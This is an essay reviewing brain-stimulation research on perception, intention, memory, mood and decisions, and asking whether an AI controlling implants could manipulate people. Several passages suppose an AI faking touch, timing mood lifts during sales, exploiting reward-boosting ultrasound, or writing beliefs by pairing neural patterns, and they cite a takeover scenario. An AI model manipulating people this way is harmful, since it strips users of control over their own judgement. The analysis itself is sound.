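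Stimulation is a very slow way to get messages into a mind. Beauchamp's fastest test reached 86 shapes a minute, but the participant only had to say whether a line went up or down. In a 1976 experiment that Beauchamp and colleagues cite, a blind volunteer read braille-like patterns of phosphenes at 30 characters a minute with 85% accuracy. That is about six words a minute, whereas most sighted adults read more than 200. At that speed, the imaginary implant that spells out an argument for switching pensions would take over 15 minutes to deliver a hundred words, which the wearer could read in an email in half a minute.

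### Visual prostheses now in people, and Blindsight

A team led from the Illinois Institute of Technology developed the largest of these human implants, the intracortical visual prosthesis. On 29 October 2026, Rush University Medical Center announced that its surgeons had implanted it in a third person, after operations in 2022 and 2024. *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see* (Laws, 2026) reports that the latest participant received 34 wireless stimulators with a total of 544 electrodes. Unlike in the first two operations, the surgeons aimed for exact locations on the brain.

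The announcement describes the surgery but gives little detail about what the third participant can see. The team compares the expected vision to looking through the holes of a colander. This vision will not be good enough to recognise a relative's face, read, or do without a cane. The trial is meant to test whether the device helps people with tasks that need some sight, and the next stage is to try it outside the laboratory. Fernández and colleagues cite estimates that about 700 electrodes could be enough for a blind person to get around by sight.

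Neuralink's competing device, Blindsight, would send a camera's pictures to the visual cortex. As of 4 December 2026, there were no reports that anyone had received one. In June 2025 Musk said the first implants would come within six to twelve months, but AI Shift News' *Neuralink Blindsight* points out that this deadline passed. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says Neuralink is ready to cure blindness* reports that by November 2026 he was saying the engineering was ready and the device was waiting only for regulators. In early December he said the first implantation was close, according to Juan Manuel Delgado's *Neuralink se acerca a uno de los mayores sueños de Elon Musk* (2026). The US Food and Drug Administration gave Blindsight a "breakthrough" designation in 2024, but zhangguanghua's *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon* (2026) explains that this only speeds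 up the review and does not mean the device is safe or effective.

Musk also says that Blindsight will work for people who have never seen. The results from Fernández's volunteer can't support that, because she could see for decades before she went blind. More electrodes should help, and monkeys with 1,024 of them in the visual cortex have recognised simple shapes, movements and letters. But adding electrodes won't by itself stop phosphenes from merging.

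### Touch without contact

The cortex also contains a map of the body, and applying current to it produces feelings that seem to come from the skin. In *Intracortical microstimulation of human somatosensory cortex*, Flesher, Collinger and colleagues (2016) worked with a man whose spinal cord injury had left him with little feeling in his hands. They put 64 electrodes in the part of his cortex that represents the hand, and 59 produced a sensation. He felt pressure or tingling at particular places on his fingers and palm. Stronger current produced more intense sensations, and their locations stayed stable for months.

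The team later connected these electrodes to sensors on a robotic arm, which he controlled through other electrodes in his motor cortex. When he could feel the robot's fingers make contact, the median time he needed to pick up and move an object fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2.

Researchers can now also produce touch sensations more complex than isolated points. In *Tactile edges and motion via patterned microstimulation of the human somatosensory cortex* (2025), Valle, Alamri and colleagues stimulated several electrodes together, and participants felt edges. When the researchers stimulated electrodes in sequence, participants felt as if something were moving across their skin, and the researchers could control its speed and direction.

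The robotic arm is useful because the touch it evokes corresponds to a real object. But the electrodes could send the brain the same signal with no object there, so an AI that controlled them could give the man false evidence about what his robotic hand was holding. He could check by looking, which he couldn't do with a false mood. But someone who relied on the same AI for both sight and touch would have fewer ways to check.

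### Being moved and wanting to move

Current in the motor cortex makes muscles contract without the person intending to move. People usually recognise that these movements are not their own, and Penfield's patients would tell him that he had moved their hand. One of Fox's patients reported a foot "pushing down", and another briefly could not move their fingers.

Stimulating other sites produces something closer to an intention. In *Functional organization of human supplementary motor cortex studied by electrical stimulation*, Fried, Katz and colleagues (1991) stimulated the supplementary motor area in 13 patients with epilepsy. This area lies on the inner surface of each hemisphere and helps to prepare movements. At some sites, patients felt an urge to move a part of the body, or felt that it was about to move. A stronger current at the same site often produced movement.

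Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009) separated the two more clearly in *Movement intention after parietal cortex stimulation in humans*. They stimulated seven patients who were awake during surgery for brain tumours. Current in the right parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, made patients want to move their left hand, arm or foot. On the left side, it made them want to move their lips or talk. When the researchers raised the current, patients believed they had made the movement, although sensors on their muscles detected nothing. Current in the premotor cortex, further forward, made patients move their mouths or limbs, but they firmly denied having done so.

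This is probably the most worrying result in this area for anyone who expects people to notice interference. A patient whose hand jerks knows that something outside moved it, but these patients felt a wish that seemed their own, and some were wrong about whether they had acted on it.

However, the wishes were only for very simple acts, such as moving a hand. niplav's takeover scenario needs far more control over intentions than that. The effect is also hard to find. In 67 patients, Fox and colleagues never saw an intention of the kind Desmurget reported, although one patient described an urge to squeeze their fingers, which then "just closed by themselves".

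### Penfield's memories

Penfield's most famous patients heard music or voices, or saw scenes that seemed to come from their past, when he stimulated the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain. He called these "experiential responses." They could be vivid, and a few patients heard the same tune again when he restimulated the same spot. Penfield thought he had found a permanent record of everything a person had ever paid attention to.

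The responses were rare even in Penfield's own work. In *The brain's record of auditory and visual experience* (1963), Penfield and Perot counted them in 40 of the 520 patients whose temporal lobes Penfield had stimulated, or 7.7%. In *On the permanence of stored information in the human brain* (1980), Loftus and Loftus argued that many of the responses looked more like dreams, or scenes the patient had pieced together, than memories of real events.

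Later studies mostly support this more modest view. Halgren, Walter and colleagues (1978), in *Mental phenomena evoked by electrical stimulation of the human hippocampal formation and amygdala*, stimulated structures deep in the temporal lobes of 36 patients 3,495 times. Only 267 stimulations (7.6%) evoked any mental experience, and these experiences included fear, hallucinations and déjà vu as well as memories. The experiences seemed to depend more on the person than on the electrode's exact position.

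*Memory scrutinized through electrical brain stimulation* (Curot, Busigny and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 80 years of cases. Stimulation had evoked almost every type of memory, from general knowledge to familiar faces, but most had little detail and few were of a specific event. About 94% came from stimulating the temporal lobe. The site had some influence on the type of memory, since only stimulating the hippocampus, a structure essential for forming new memories, produced memories of specific events. Fox's map leaves out the hippocampus, partly because current there often set off seizures or abnormal discharges in these patients. The map therefore probably understates how often stimulation can evoke a memory, though Halgren's figures suggest the true rate is still low.

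The current sometimes brings back part of a memory the patient already has, but the doctor doesn't choose which memory and finds out what it was when the patient describes it. If the responses were repeatable, an AI could record what each electrode evoked and use the helpful ones again. It might be able to remind someone of their grandmother's kitchen that way, but only if an electrode happened to bring it back.

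It may be easier to influence which new experiences people remember. Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues (2018), in *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory*, showed lists of words to 25 patients with implanted electrodes. A program learned to recognise from each patient's brain activity when they were likely to forget a word, and stimulated the temporal lobe at those moments. Patients became about 15% more likely to recall the words. The program only had to detect whether the brain was storing a word well, not how it stored that word. An AI with the same equipment might help someone remember the AI's arguments without helping them remember anything else. However, lists of words are very different from arguments, and a good set of notes might improve recall by at least as much.

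## Moods, motives and choices altered by stimulation

Electrical stimulation can change how someone feels about whatever is on their mind, even if it cannot pick out a particular memory. Some of the clearest evidence came by accident. In 1999, Bejjani and colleagues described a woman with Parkinson's disease and no history of depression. Seconds after doctors switched on one contact of her DBS electrode, she began to cry and said she no longer wanted to live. Her despair lifted within 90 seconds after they switched it off.

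Simmons and Dashtipour (2015), in *The Quantitative Measurement of Reversible Acute Depression after Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation*, used a questionnaire to measure a similar episode. Their patient became depressed within 90 seconds and recovered as soon as they changed the stimulator's setting. He scored 15 before the episode, 19 during it and 6 afterwards, with higher scores meaning deeper depression. His score fell much more than it had risen, so relief, or just answering the same questions three times, probably affected the result.

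Stimulation can also cause fear. *Stimulation dependent induction of fear and depression in deep brain stimulation* (Sabolek, Uttner and colleagues, 2009) describes a 58-year-old man who felt severe fear whenever surgeons tested an electrode in his left subthalamic nucleus. His heart raced and he sweated. After the operation his movements were excellent, but he became depressed, and treatment didn't help. The depression ended abruptly when his doctors switched to a different contact on the electrode.

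Nobody intended to cause these feelings, and Accolla and Pollo (2019), in *Mood Effects After Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, call the effects on mood difficult to predict. But once someone has found a contact that causes fear, they may be able to cause it again by switching that contact on.

### Better moods and a sense of determination

Vikram Rao and colleagues looked for brain sites where stimulation improves mood. Their 25 participants had electrodes implanted because of epilepsy, according to WJCT's *Scientists Improve Mood By Stimulating A Brain Area Above The Eyes*. Stimulating many of the sites had no effect on mood, but people felt better almost immediately when the researchers stimulated the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. Stronger current helped more, according to a summary of the study in *Effects of Bilateral Subthalamic Nucleus Stimulation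 on Depressive Symptoms*, but Science News' *Zaps to a certain spot in the brain may ease depression* reports that only patients who started with moderate or severe symptoms improved. Brooks (2018) reports in *Brain Stimulation of Novel Target Improves Depression* that Helen Mayberg, a pioneer of deep brain stimulation for depression, urged caution about the data.

If the result holds, stimulating this site would do little for a customer who already felt fine, so it would not be much use to the imaginary salesperson who lifts customers' moods during a loan pitch. Heath's experiments with pleasure suggest that other sites may not have that limit.

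In *The will to persevere induced by electrical stimulation*, Parvizi, Rangarajan and colleagues (2013) stimulated the anterior midcingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the brain, in two patients with epilepsy. The stimulation made both patients expect a challenge and feel determined to overcome it, which is more complicated than a good or bad mood. One had a shaky feeling in his chest and a sense of foreboding, but felt positive about the coming trial, according to Scientific American's *Will to Persevere Can Be Triggered by Electric Stimulation*. The controls were good for such a small study. HealthDay's *Could Electrical Brain Stimulation Boost Perseverance?* reports that patients felt none of this when the researchers stimulated areas five millimetres away, or only pretended to switch on the current.

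The patients faced no actual challenge in the room, so the current itself seems to have produced their determination. Feeling determined also differs from persevering, so the study would be stronger evidence about motivation if the patients had also kept working longer at a dull or difficult task.

### Algorithms that treat depression

Closed-loop deep brain stimulation for depression is the closest existing case of an algorithm adjusting someone's mood. *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues, 2021) describes the treatment of a 36-year-old woman who had been severely depressed since childhood. Several drug combinations had failed, as had electroconvulsive therapy.

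The team first put ten temporary electrodes in her brain for ten days. They stimulated different sites and recorded her brain activity while she rated her symptoms hundreds of times. Some sites reduced her anxiety, while others gave her energy or restored pleasure, and the benefit depended on her state of mind at the time, according to UCSF's *Personalized Brain Stimulation Alleviates Severe Depression Symptoms* (2021). The most consistent improvement came from the ventral capsule and ventral striatum, neighbouring areas involved in reward, where stimulation helped in 11 of 13 trials.

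A machine-learning program then searched the recordings for a sign of her worst periods. It distinguished bad periods from better ones with 77% accuracy using fast activity in the amygdala, called gamma activity. The surgeons replaced the temporary electrodes with a permanent device that recorded from the amygdala and stimulated the reward area. When the gamma signal crossed a threshold, the device delivered six seconds of current, too weak for her to feel. The signal crossed the threshold an average of 468 times a day, so the team capped treatment at 300 bursts a day to protect her sleep.

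The patient's score on a standard depression scale fell from 33 to 14 in twelve days. Some months later it was below 10, which counts as remission. But the study had only one patient, the clinicians sometimes knew which setting was on, and the team did not design the study to test whether the treatment works.

Researchers used machine learning to find the signal, but the device that ran every day only compared one number with a threshold. It worked without information about why she was sad, and would presumably respond in the same way to grief if grief raised the same signal. Such a device is easier to build than an AI that understands its user, but it is also less able to push the user towards anything in particular.

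Sham controls, in which patients have the device but receive no current, are especially important here because depression varies over time and people who have just had brain surgery may expect to improve. *Personalized Closed-Loop DBS for Severe Treatment-Resistant Major Depression* summarises the two largest sham-controlled trials of conventional DBS, neither of which found a significant benefit. More recent results look far better, but they come from periods without a sham group.

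| Study | Patients | Share who responded | Share who responded to sham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventral capsule trial, 2015, in Krystal and colleagues | 29 | 20% | 14% |
| Subcallosal cingulate trial, 2017, in Krystal and colleagues | 90 | 20% | 17% |
| Ruijin Hospital, Shanghai, 2025 | 26 | 50% | No sham in this phase |
| DeepAxtiv, Zhejiang University, 2026 | 6 | 100% | No sham group |

The Ruijin figures come from *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The system was not closed-loop, and doctors adjusted its settings about every two weeks when needed. Of the 26 patients, 35% reached remission. The team then ran a blinded comparison with sham stimulation and is reporting the clinical results separately. Slow "theta" activity at the main stimulation site rose and fell with depression scores, but the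 correlation was only 0.42, so the signal would be an unreliable guide to one person's mood at a given time. Real stimulation reduced this activity more than sham did.

Unlike the system Scangos tested, DeepAxtiv also adjusts its stimulation settings in response to brain activity. Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026) reports that all six patients responded within eight weeks and five reached remission. The team has not disclosed which depression scale it used. In one patient, symptoms returned when doctors turned the stimulation off and eased when they turned it back on. That is better evidence than the response rate, but there is no report that anyone hid the changes from her.

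Better tests are under way. In the TRANSCEND trial, surgeons implant a conventional stimulator in about 100 adults and turn on only half of the devices, according to Daily Bruin's *UCLA researchers may be able to treat depression by stimulating the brain* (2026). Scangos's patient was the first in PRESIDIO, a planned trial of 12 people. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* explains that the trial's last stage compares closed-loop stimulation with bursts at fixed times, without telling patients which they are getting. This would show whether responding to the brain signal adds anything. The trial's register entry, *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Major Depression*, still listed it as recruiting in August 2026. *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders*, a 2025 review, found just five closed-loop studies, each with one to five patients.

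Even with a cooperative patient and months to adjust the settings, doctors can't yet count on improving the patient's mood. An AI would face the same problem, although it could try many more settings than a doctor. Some patients already choose their own settings. Sixth Tone describes a man in Shanghai who uses a phone app to switch his implant to "work mode" each morning, which he says powers him up.

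### Deciding too quickly

Stimulation can also change how long people think before choosing. *Effects of deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* describes a 2007 experiment by Michael Frank and colleagues with Parkinson's patients who had DBS of the subthalamic nucleus. Patients chose between symbols with different chances of reward. People usually slow down when the chances are close, such as 80% and 70%. Healthy older people slowed down, as did the patients when their stimulators were off. With stimulation on, the patients chose faster in these close cases than in the easy ones.

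Frank proposes that when options conflict, the subthalamic nucleus normally holds back every response for a moment so that the person has time to weigh them, and that DBS interferes with this pause.

Later results are mixed. *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson’s Disease* reviews four studies of difficult choices, with 65 patients altogether. Two found that stimulation made people more impulsive when the choice was hard, and two found no significant effect. *In Parkinson’s disease dopaminergic medication and deep brain stimulation*, a 2024 study of 20 patients, found that stimulation combined with medication made people worse at holding back movements. The combination did not change how much evidence they gathered before deciding, or how much they preferred a small reward now to a bigger one later. In a study of 40 patients, *No Effect of Subthalamic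 Deep Brain Stimulation on Intertemporal Decision-Making*, Seinstra, Wojtecki and colleagues (2016) also found no effect on choices between sooner and later rewards.

So the stimulation may make people hasty without making them short-sighted in general. Haste doesn't favour either option by itself, but it could increase an AI's influence if the AI had already arranged the screen to make the option it was steering people towards the easiest to pick.

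### Tipping a monkey's judgement

A current can favour one answer over another only if it reaches neurons that represent the favoured answer. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes how this works in monkeys.

Each monkey watched a cloud of flickering dots. Some moved together in one direction, while the rest appeared at random places. After a second or two the dots disappeared, and the monkey looked at one of two lights to report which way they had moved. It got a drink if it was right. The researchers varied the percentage of dots that moved together, so that some trials were easy and others were close to guesswork.

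The researchers had put an electrode in the middle temporal area, where more than 90% of neurons respond best to motion in a particular direction, and neighbouring neurons tend to respond best to the same one. On half the trials, the electrode delivered a weak current of 10 microamperes for as long as the dots were visible. On those trials, the monkeys more often chose the direction that the stimulated neurons responded best to, as if the researchers had added dots moving that way.

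A simple model shows when a push like this matters. Let *P* be the chance that the monkey chooses the favoured direction. Let *m* be the percentage of dots that really move that way, with a minus sign if they move the opposite way, and let *s* be the percentage of dots that the current is worth. Then

ln[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = *k*(*m* + *s*)

where *k* is the monkey's sensitivity to motion. In one session a monkey was right 82% of the time when 6.1% of the dots moved together, which makes *k* about 0.25. Suppose, for illustration, that the current is also worth 6.1% of the dots. It then multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by about 4.6, whatever the dots are doing.

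| Dots moving against the favoured direction | Chance of the favoured answer without current | With current |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 82% |
| 6.1% | 18% | 50% |
| 12.2% | 5% | 18% |
| 24.4% | 0.2% | 1% |

The current changes about one in three of the monkey's answers when the dots give no evidence of direction, but fewer than one in a hundred when a quarter of the dots clearly move the other way. Choosing between two similar phone contracts is closer to the first row, and deciding whether to give a stranger your savings may be closer to the last.

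The experiment depended on the orderly arrangement of this part of the brain. Association areas are probably less orderly, so there may be no single spot where stimulation would push someone towards choosing the cheaper contract.

In a 2012 study, the neuroscientists Ken-ichi Amemori and Ann Graybiel let monkeys accept or refuse offers that combined food with an unpleasant puff of air to the face. The researchers recorded from the pregenual anterior cingulate cortex, near the front of the brain, where some neurons responded to the good side of an offer and others to the bad side. The two kinds were mixed together in most of the area, but neurons that responded to the bad side were more common in one small zone. Stimulating that zone, but not the rest of the area, made the monkeys refuse more offers. An anti-anxiety drug blocked the effect.

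This pessimism was more specific than a low mood, because it changed how the monkeys weighed an offer's drawbacks against its benefits. But it applied to mixed offers in general. To turn the monkeys against one particular offer, someone would have to switch the current on while that offer was on the screen and off for the others.

### Ultrasound aimed at reward

Until recently, reaching structures this deep in a person's brain required surgery. In *Non-invasive ultrasonic neuromodulation of the human nucleus accumbens impacts reward sensitivity*, Yaakub, Eraifej and colleagues (2025) instead used focused ultrasound on 26 healthy adults to target the nucleus accumbens, which helps people learn from rewards. Each participant came for three sessions at least a week apart. In one, they received 80 seconds of ultrasound to the left nucleus accumbens. In another, they received the same to a control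 site, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex. The third was a sham in which they only heard the device. Participants didn't seem to notice any difference between the sessions.

Afterwards, participants spent about an hour in a brain scanner playing a game in which they had to learn which of three symbols won most often. The best symbol changed every 25 trials. After ultrasound to the nucleus accumbens, people were more likely to choose a symbol again when it had won than they were after sham, by 0.53 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a medium effect. Compared with ultrasound to the control site, the difference was 0.69. People also learned faster from rewards than after sham, by 0.59 standard deviations.

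People learned from unrewarded choices at the same rate as before. There was no significant difference in their accuracy once they had learned the best symbol, or in how often they kept choosing an old favourite after it stopped bringing rewards. Ultrasound to the control site had no significant effect on how people responded to wins.

The stronger response to reward made people more likely to find the best symbol, but it also made them return to a poor symbol after a lucky win, even when a better one was available. They didn't do this after sham stimulation. An AI that controlled the wins could let someone win early, much as a loot box does, on whichever option it preferred, and the ultrasound would strengthen the win's effect on later choices.

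However, the direction of the effect is hard to predict. Yaakub and colleagues gave the same game to three women who had DBS electrodes implanted in the nucleus accumbens to treat severe anorexia. Switching on the current made wins matter less to them. The researchers think their ultrasound excited the area while the electrical pulses inhibited it, though the women were also unusually sensitive to reward to begin with.

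Ultrasound may also weaken desires. *Focused ultrasound neuromodulation for psychiatric disorders*, a 2026 review, describes a trial with four people in treatment for opioid addiction. Two received a higher dose to the nucleus accumbens on both sides of the brain, and they then felt much less craving when they saw reminders of drugs. *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation* reports that craving fell by about 90% in later work on severe opioid addiction. Urine tests showed that seven of eight people were abstinent after 30 days and five of eight after 90. But the participants all knew they were getting the treatment, and sham-controlled trials were still pending in spring 2026, so nobody yet knows how much of the improvement came from the ultrasound.

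### From a state to a particular decision

In these studies, stimulation almost always affected people by shifting their general state. It made them sad, determined, hasty or keener on rewards, but what they felt that way about depended on their situation. Stimulation pushed judgement towards a particular answer only in the monkeys looking at dots, and this required two known options and an electrode among neurons that represented one of them.

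An AI might not need that kind of precision if it also chose what a person saw. It could brighten their mood while one flat was on the screen and let it fade before showing the next. None of the human experiments above tried this. Electrodes would suit the task because they can change a mood within seconds. Ultrasound of the kind Yaakub and colleagues used would be too slow to wear off, since its effects lasted for much of an hour and would influence how the person felt about every flat.

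Such pushes could also be valuable to whoever controls them even if they were too small to notice. If a well-timed lift in mood multiplied the odds of a purchase by 1.5, a person with an even chance of buying would buy 60% of the time instead of 50%. Over a hundred such decisions, the seller would gain about ten sales, though nobody could identify which purchases the device had caused.

The dot model's reassuring result, that firm choices barely move, holds only when the push is modest. Bejjani's patient was presumably far from indifferent about staying alive, yet a few seconds of current made her say she wanted to die. A mood change that large can undo a settled preference, even when the person controlling the current has not chosen which preference to undo.

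## Whether a belief could be written into a brain

Brain stimulation has made people sad, determined and hasty, but nobody has used it to make a person believe a specific claim, such as that a certain bank is safe. An AI that could implant beliefs this way would hardly need to persuade anyone. Some of the obstacles are limits of today's hardware, but others come from what a belief is, and more electrodes would not remove those.

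### Which neurons hold a belief

Nobody knows how a brain stores a belief about a bank. The closest thing researchers can find and switch on is a mouse's memory of a place. When a mouse explores a new box, 2–6% of the cells in its dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, become active (Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014, *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*). A different box activates a different set. These cells look like their neighbours, so researchers can identify them only by tagging or recording them while they are active.

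A recording from one person's brain probably wouldn't work as a template for another's, because each brain develops through its own history. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, makes a similar point about skills. If engineers copied a pattern of activity from a pianist's cortex into someone else's, it would have to suit the recipient's hands, muscle control and past experience. Jiang leaves open whether an interface could write in purely factual knowledge.

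Current excites everything near an electrode, so it is also bad at picking out scattered cells. A stronger current reaches more of the target cells but also more of their neighbors, and too much current damages tissue. Heat limits stimulation too, because every stimulating circuit gives some off and engineers try to keep an implant from warming the brain by more than a degree or two.

### A rough count of channels

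The visual implant that surgeons at Rush fitted in 2026 has 544 electrodes, or one for every 158 million of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons. That ratio is not a fair measure of what writing a belief would take, since no single belief is likely to need all of those neurons.

A more generous calculation places all 544 electrodes in one small module of the visual cortex. Such a module covers half a square millimetre and contains about 100,000 neurons, according to Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. There would then be about 184 neurons per electrode. Suppose the right pattern consists of a randomly scattered 4% of the neurons, about the share that a place activates in a mouse's dentate gyrus. If an electrode activated all 184 of its neurons, about seven would belong to the pattern and 177 would not.

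The gap is even bigger when measured in possible patterns. There are roughly 2²⁴⁰⁰⁰ ways to choose 4,000 neurons out of 100,000, but 544 electrodes that are either on or off have only 2⁵⁴⁴ settings. Varying the strength and timing of the current would add settings, but neighbouring neurons would still tend to fire together.

Hardware will improve. Reaching one channel per neuron in that half square millimetre would take between seven and eight doublings of today's number of channels, which doesn't seem out of reach. Doing the same for the whole brain would take about 27 doublings.

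### A few neurons can set off many

Experiments with patterned light suggest that a device doesn't have to activate every neuron in a pattern itself, although the calculation assumes it does. For *Cortical layer–specific critical dynamics triggering perception*, Marshel, Kim and colleagues trained seven mice to lick a spout when they saw vertical stripes and to hold back when they saw horizontal ones. The researchers had made neurons in the visual cortex sensitive to light. In each mouse, they found about 40 neurons that responded mainly to vertical stripes and about 40 that responded mainly to horizontal ones. They then used shaped laser light to activate one whole group or the other while the screen showed no stripes.

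One mouse responded correctly in its first session. The other six first needed sessions that paired the laser with very faint stripes, after which they could all tell the two patterns apart by the laser alone. The mice might only have learned that one odd sensation meant water and another meant a puff of air. But they also responded correctly when the researchers switched to new neurons with the same preferences, and activity spread to neurons the laser had not touched in much the same pattern as when the mice saw real stripes. Stimulating randomly chosen neurons mostly didn't work, though the laser activated those neurons less reliably, which may account for part of the difference.

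Karl Deisseroth, who led the research, thinks about 20 neurons can be enough to create a perception, according to Medical Xpress' *Stanford team stimulates neurons to induce particular perceptions in mice's minds* (2019). *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles* (Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues, 2019) reports that activating just two well-chosen neurons made mice trained to lick when they saw a picture lick without one. The two neurons activated the rest of a group that tended to fire together, an effect called pattern completion.

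So a device may need to reach only dozens of neurons instead of thousands, but they have to be the right ones, and electrodes still can't select them. The brain must also already contain the pattern to be completed, and it has none for a belief the person doesn't hold. However, most new beliefs combine familiar ideas. Someone who doesn't yet believe the bank is safe may know the bank and what safety is, and lack only the link between them.

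### Memories implanted in animals

Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, made a link of this kind in mice. The method had four steps:

1. The researchers used genetically engineered mice and a virus so that active neurons in the dentate gyrus would build a light-sensitive channel. An antibiotic in the food blocked this, so taking it away opened a window for tagging cells.
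2. They removed the antibiotic and let each mouse explore box A, which tagged the cells active there. Then they put the antibiotic back.
3. The next day they gave the mouse electric shocks in box B while light reactivated the cells from box A.
4. Over the following two days they put the mouse in box A and in an unfamiliar box C.

The mice froze in fear in box A, where nothing bad had ever happened to them, but not in box C. When the researchers tagged the cells for box C instead, the mice froze there. Mice without the light-sensitive channel didn't show the effect, and neither did mice that received no light during the shocks. In another test, with two connected chambers, mice avoided the chamber whose tagged cells the researchers had reactivated during shocks.

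The same procedure failed in CA1, another part of the hippocampus, where the sets of cells activated by two boxes overlapped by 30%, compared with about 1% in the dentate gyrus. This suggests that writing a memory may be harder in brain areas where memories share many neurons. The false memory also interfered with the true one, since the mice were less afraid of box B than were mice shocked without the light.

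The shocks were real, and the mice had really visited box A. In *Memory formation in the absence of experience*, Vetere, Tran and colleagues (2019) replaced both the smell and the unpleasant event with direct stimulation of nerve cells. According to Scientific American's *A Successful Artificial Memory Has Been Created*, they used light to stimulate the pathway from a particular type of nerve cell in the nose, which is activated by a chemical that smells of cherry blossom. At the same time, they stimulated nerve fibres that signal something unpleasant to the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain involved in reward and learning. The mice later avoided the real smell, which they had never encountered before. When the researchers used fibres that signal reward instead, the mice were drawn to the smell. The effect depended on pairing the two kinds of stimulation during training.

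This worked because the smell has its own pathway into the brain, which is the same in every mouse of that strain. No comparable pathway exists for a belief about a bank's reputation.

Young zebra finches memorise their father's song and practise for weeks until they can sing it. Zhao, García-Oscos and colleagues (2019) used light to activate a pathway that carries information about song from the birds' hearing to their motor system, as described in *Inception of memories that guide vocal learning in the songbird*. Two of the researchers report in TheScienceBreaker's *How Does Memory Guide Learning?* that birds given long pulses of light grew up to sing abnormally long syllables, and birds given short pulses sang abnormally short ones. Destroying the pathway after the birds had formed the memory didn't disturb the song, so the memory must be stored beyond the pathway. The researchers had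 therefore changed a lasting memory without knowing exactly where it was stored.

That result suggests it may be possible to write to a brain without a complete map of it. But the light conveyed only how long a syllable should last, and the birds learned the rest through practice. The mouse experiments also conveyed very little, mainly whether a place or a smell was good or bad.

### Whether people could have these tools

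Ramirez's mice were born with an altered gene, so nobody could repeat the experiment exactly in a living person. Other methods need less genetic alteration. Marshel's team, for example, used a single virus to make neurons sensitive to light and their activity visible.

Doctors have already used similar gene therapy in the human eye. Scientific American's *Injection of Light-Sensitive Proteins Restores Blind Man's Vision* describes the first clinical success, in 2021. In May 2026, BioPharm International reported early improvements in vision from a six-patient, open-label trial of another such therapy, RV-001.

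The brain is a harder target because it isn't transparent and surgeons can't reach it as easily. Refractor lists some of the problems. Patients would need implanted light sources, and doctors would have to control the light's intensity to avoid damaging tissue. The viruses can provoke immune reactions, and nobody knows how long the added genes would keep working in a person. Marshel's mice also had their heads fixed under a large microscope, which reached a block of tissue less than a millimetre across.

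The graft in Neuralink's patent would leave the patient's own neurons unaltered. The person's existing memories are in those neurons rather than in the graft, so the device would still have to influence them indirectly.

### AI that searches for the right stimulation

An AI could help find which stimulation produces a chosen pattern of activity. It would first deliver many small stimulations and record how the neurons respond. From these recordings it would train a model *f* that predicts the response to a stimulation *u* when the brain is in state *x*. To produce a target pattern *y*, it would then look for the *u* that makes this sum as small as possible:

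‖*f*(*u*, *x*) − *y*‖² + *c*(*u*)

The first term measures how far the predicted activity is from the target, and *c*(*u*) is a penalty for settings that are unsafe or use a lot of power. After each attempt, the AI would compare the actual response with its prediction and improve the model.

Researchers have tried related methods. A memory prosthesis developed with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency, uses a model of each patient's hippocampus to predict, from activity in one part, what the next part should do. Electrodes then deliver a pattern of stimulation based on that prediction. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan and colleagues showed that some control over neurons is possible through the eyes alone. They used an artificial neural network to design images that drove chosen groups of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex beyond their natural levels of activity.

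For a new belief, though, nobody knows what *y* should be. Engineers can record how neurons respond to stripes and replay that activity, but they can't record a belief the person has never held. An AI could try stimulations without a target pattern until the person said they trusted the bank. But each yes or no would provide very little information, so the AI would have to ask the same question thousands of times, and the person would probably become suspicious.

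The AI might do better with Ramirez's approach. It could record how the person's brain responds to the bank and to things they already trust, and then evoke both responses together. If that worked in people, the bank might come to feel trustworthy, much as box A came to feel dangerous to the mice.

### Tom's brother in Cleveland

Even perfect control over neurons might not be enough to write a belief into a brain. In *Brain Writing and Mind Reading*, Dennett (1975) imagines a surgeon who wires into a man called Tom the false belief that he has an older brother living in Cleveland. When a friend asks whether he has any siblings, Tom mentions the brother, but he has no answer when the friend asks for the brother's name. Perhaps Tom then realises that he has no brother and can't think why he said so, in which case the belief hasn't survived. Or perhaps he insists that he is an only child with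 an older brother in Cleveland. He would then be repeating a sentence without seeming to grasp what it means, so it is doubtful that he believes it.

This reflects holism, the philosophical view that what a belief is depends partly on its connections to many others. For example, believing you have a brother is tied to believing that you share a parent, and probably to memories you have in common. In a talk for Big Think, Dennett argues that the brain can't store beliefs like a library of separate sentences. If he is right, a surgeon couldn't add a belief by inserting a single sentence.

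The argument is strongest for beliefs that affect much of a person's life. If the surgeon had made Tom believe that a shop closes at six, hardly anything he knew would contradict it. People also live with inconsistent beliefs, and Tom might invent a name for his brother instead of giving up the belief that he has one.

The surgeon could add a name and some childhood memories too, but each addition would raise further questions. This is less of a problem with words. If Tom's mother told him that he had a half-brother in Cleveland, he would work out the implications himself and adjust his other beliefs to fit. A convincing lie may therefore be a better way to install a complicated belief than an electrode.

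### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Their estimate is a reason to doubt that getting information faster through a neural link would help much, although many people want a link because they expect it to provide that speed.

A skilled typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or two words a second. With five characters to a word and about one bit per character, since English is so predictable, that makes

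2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second.

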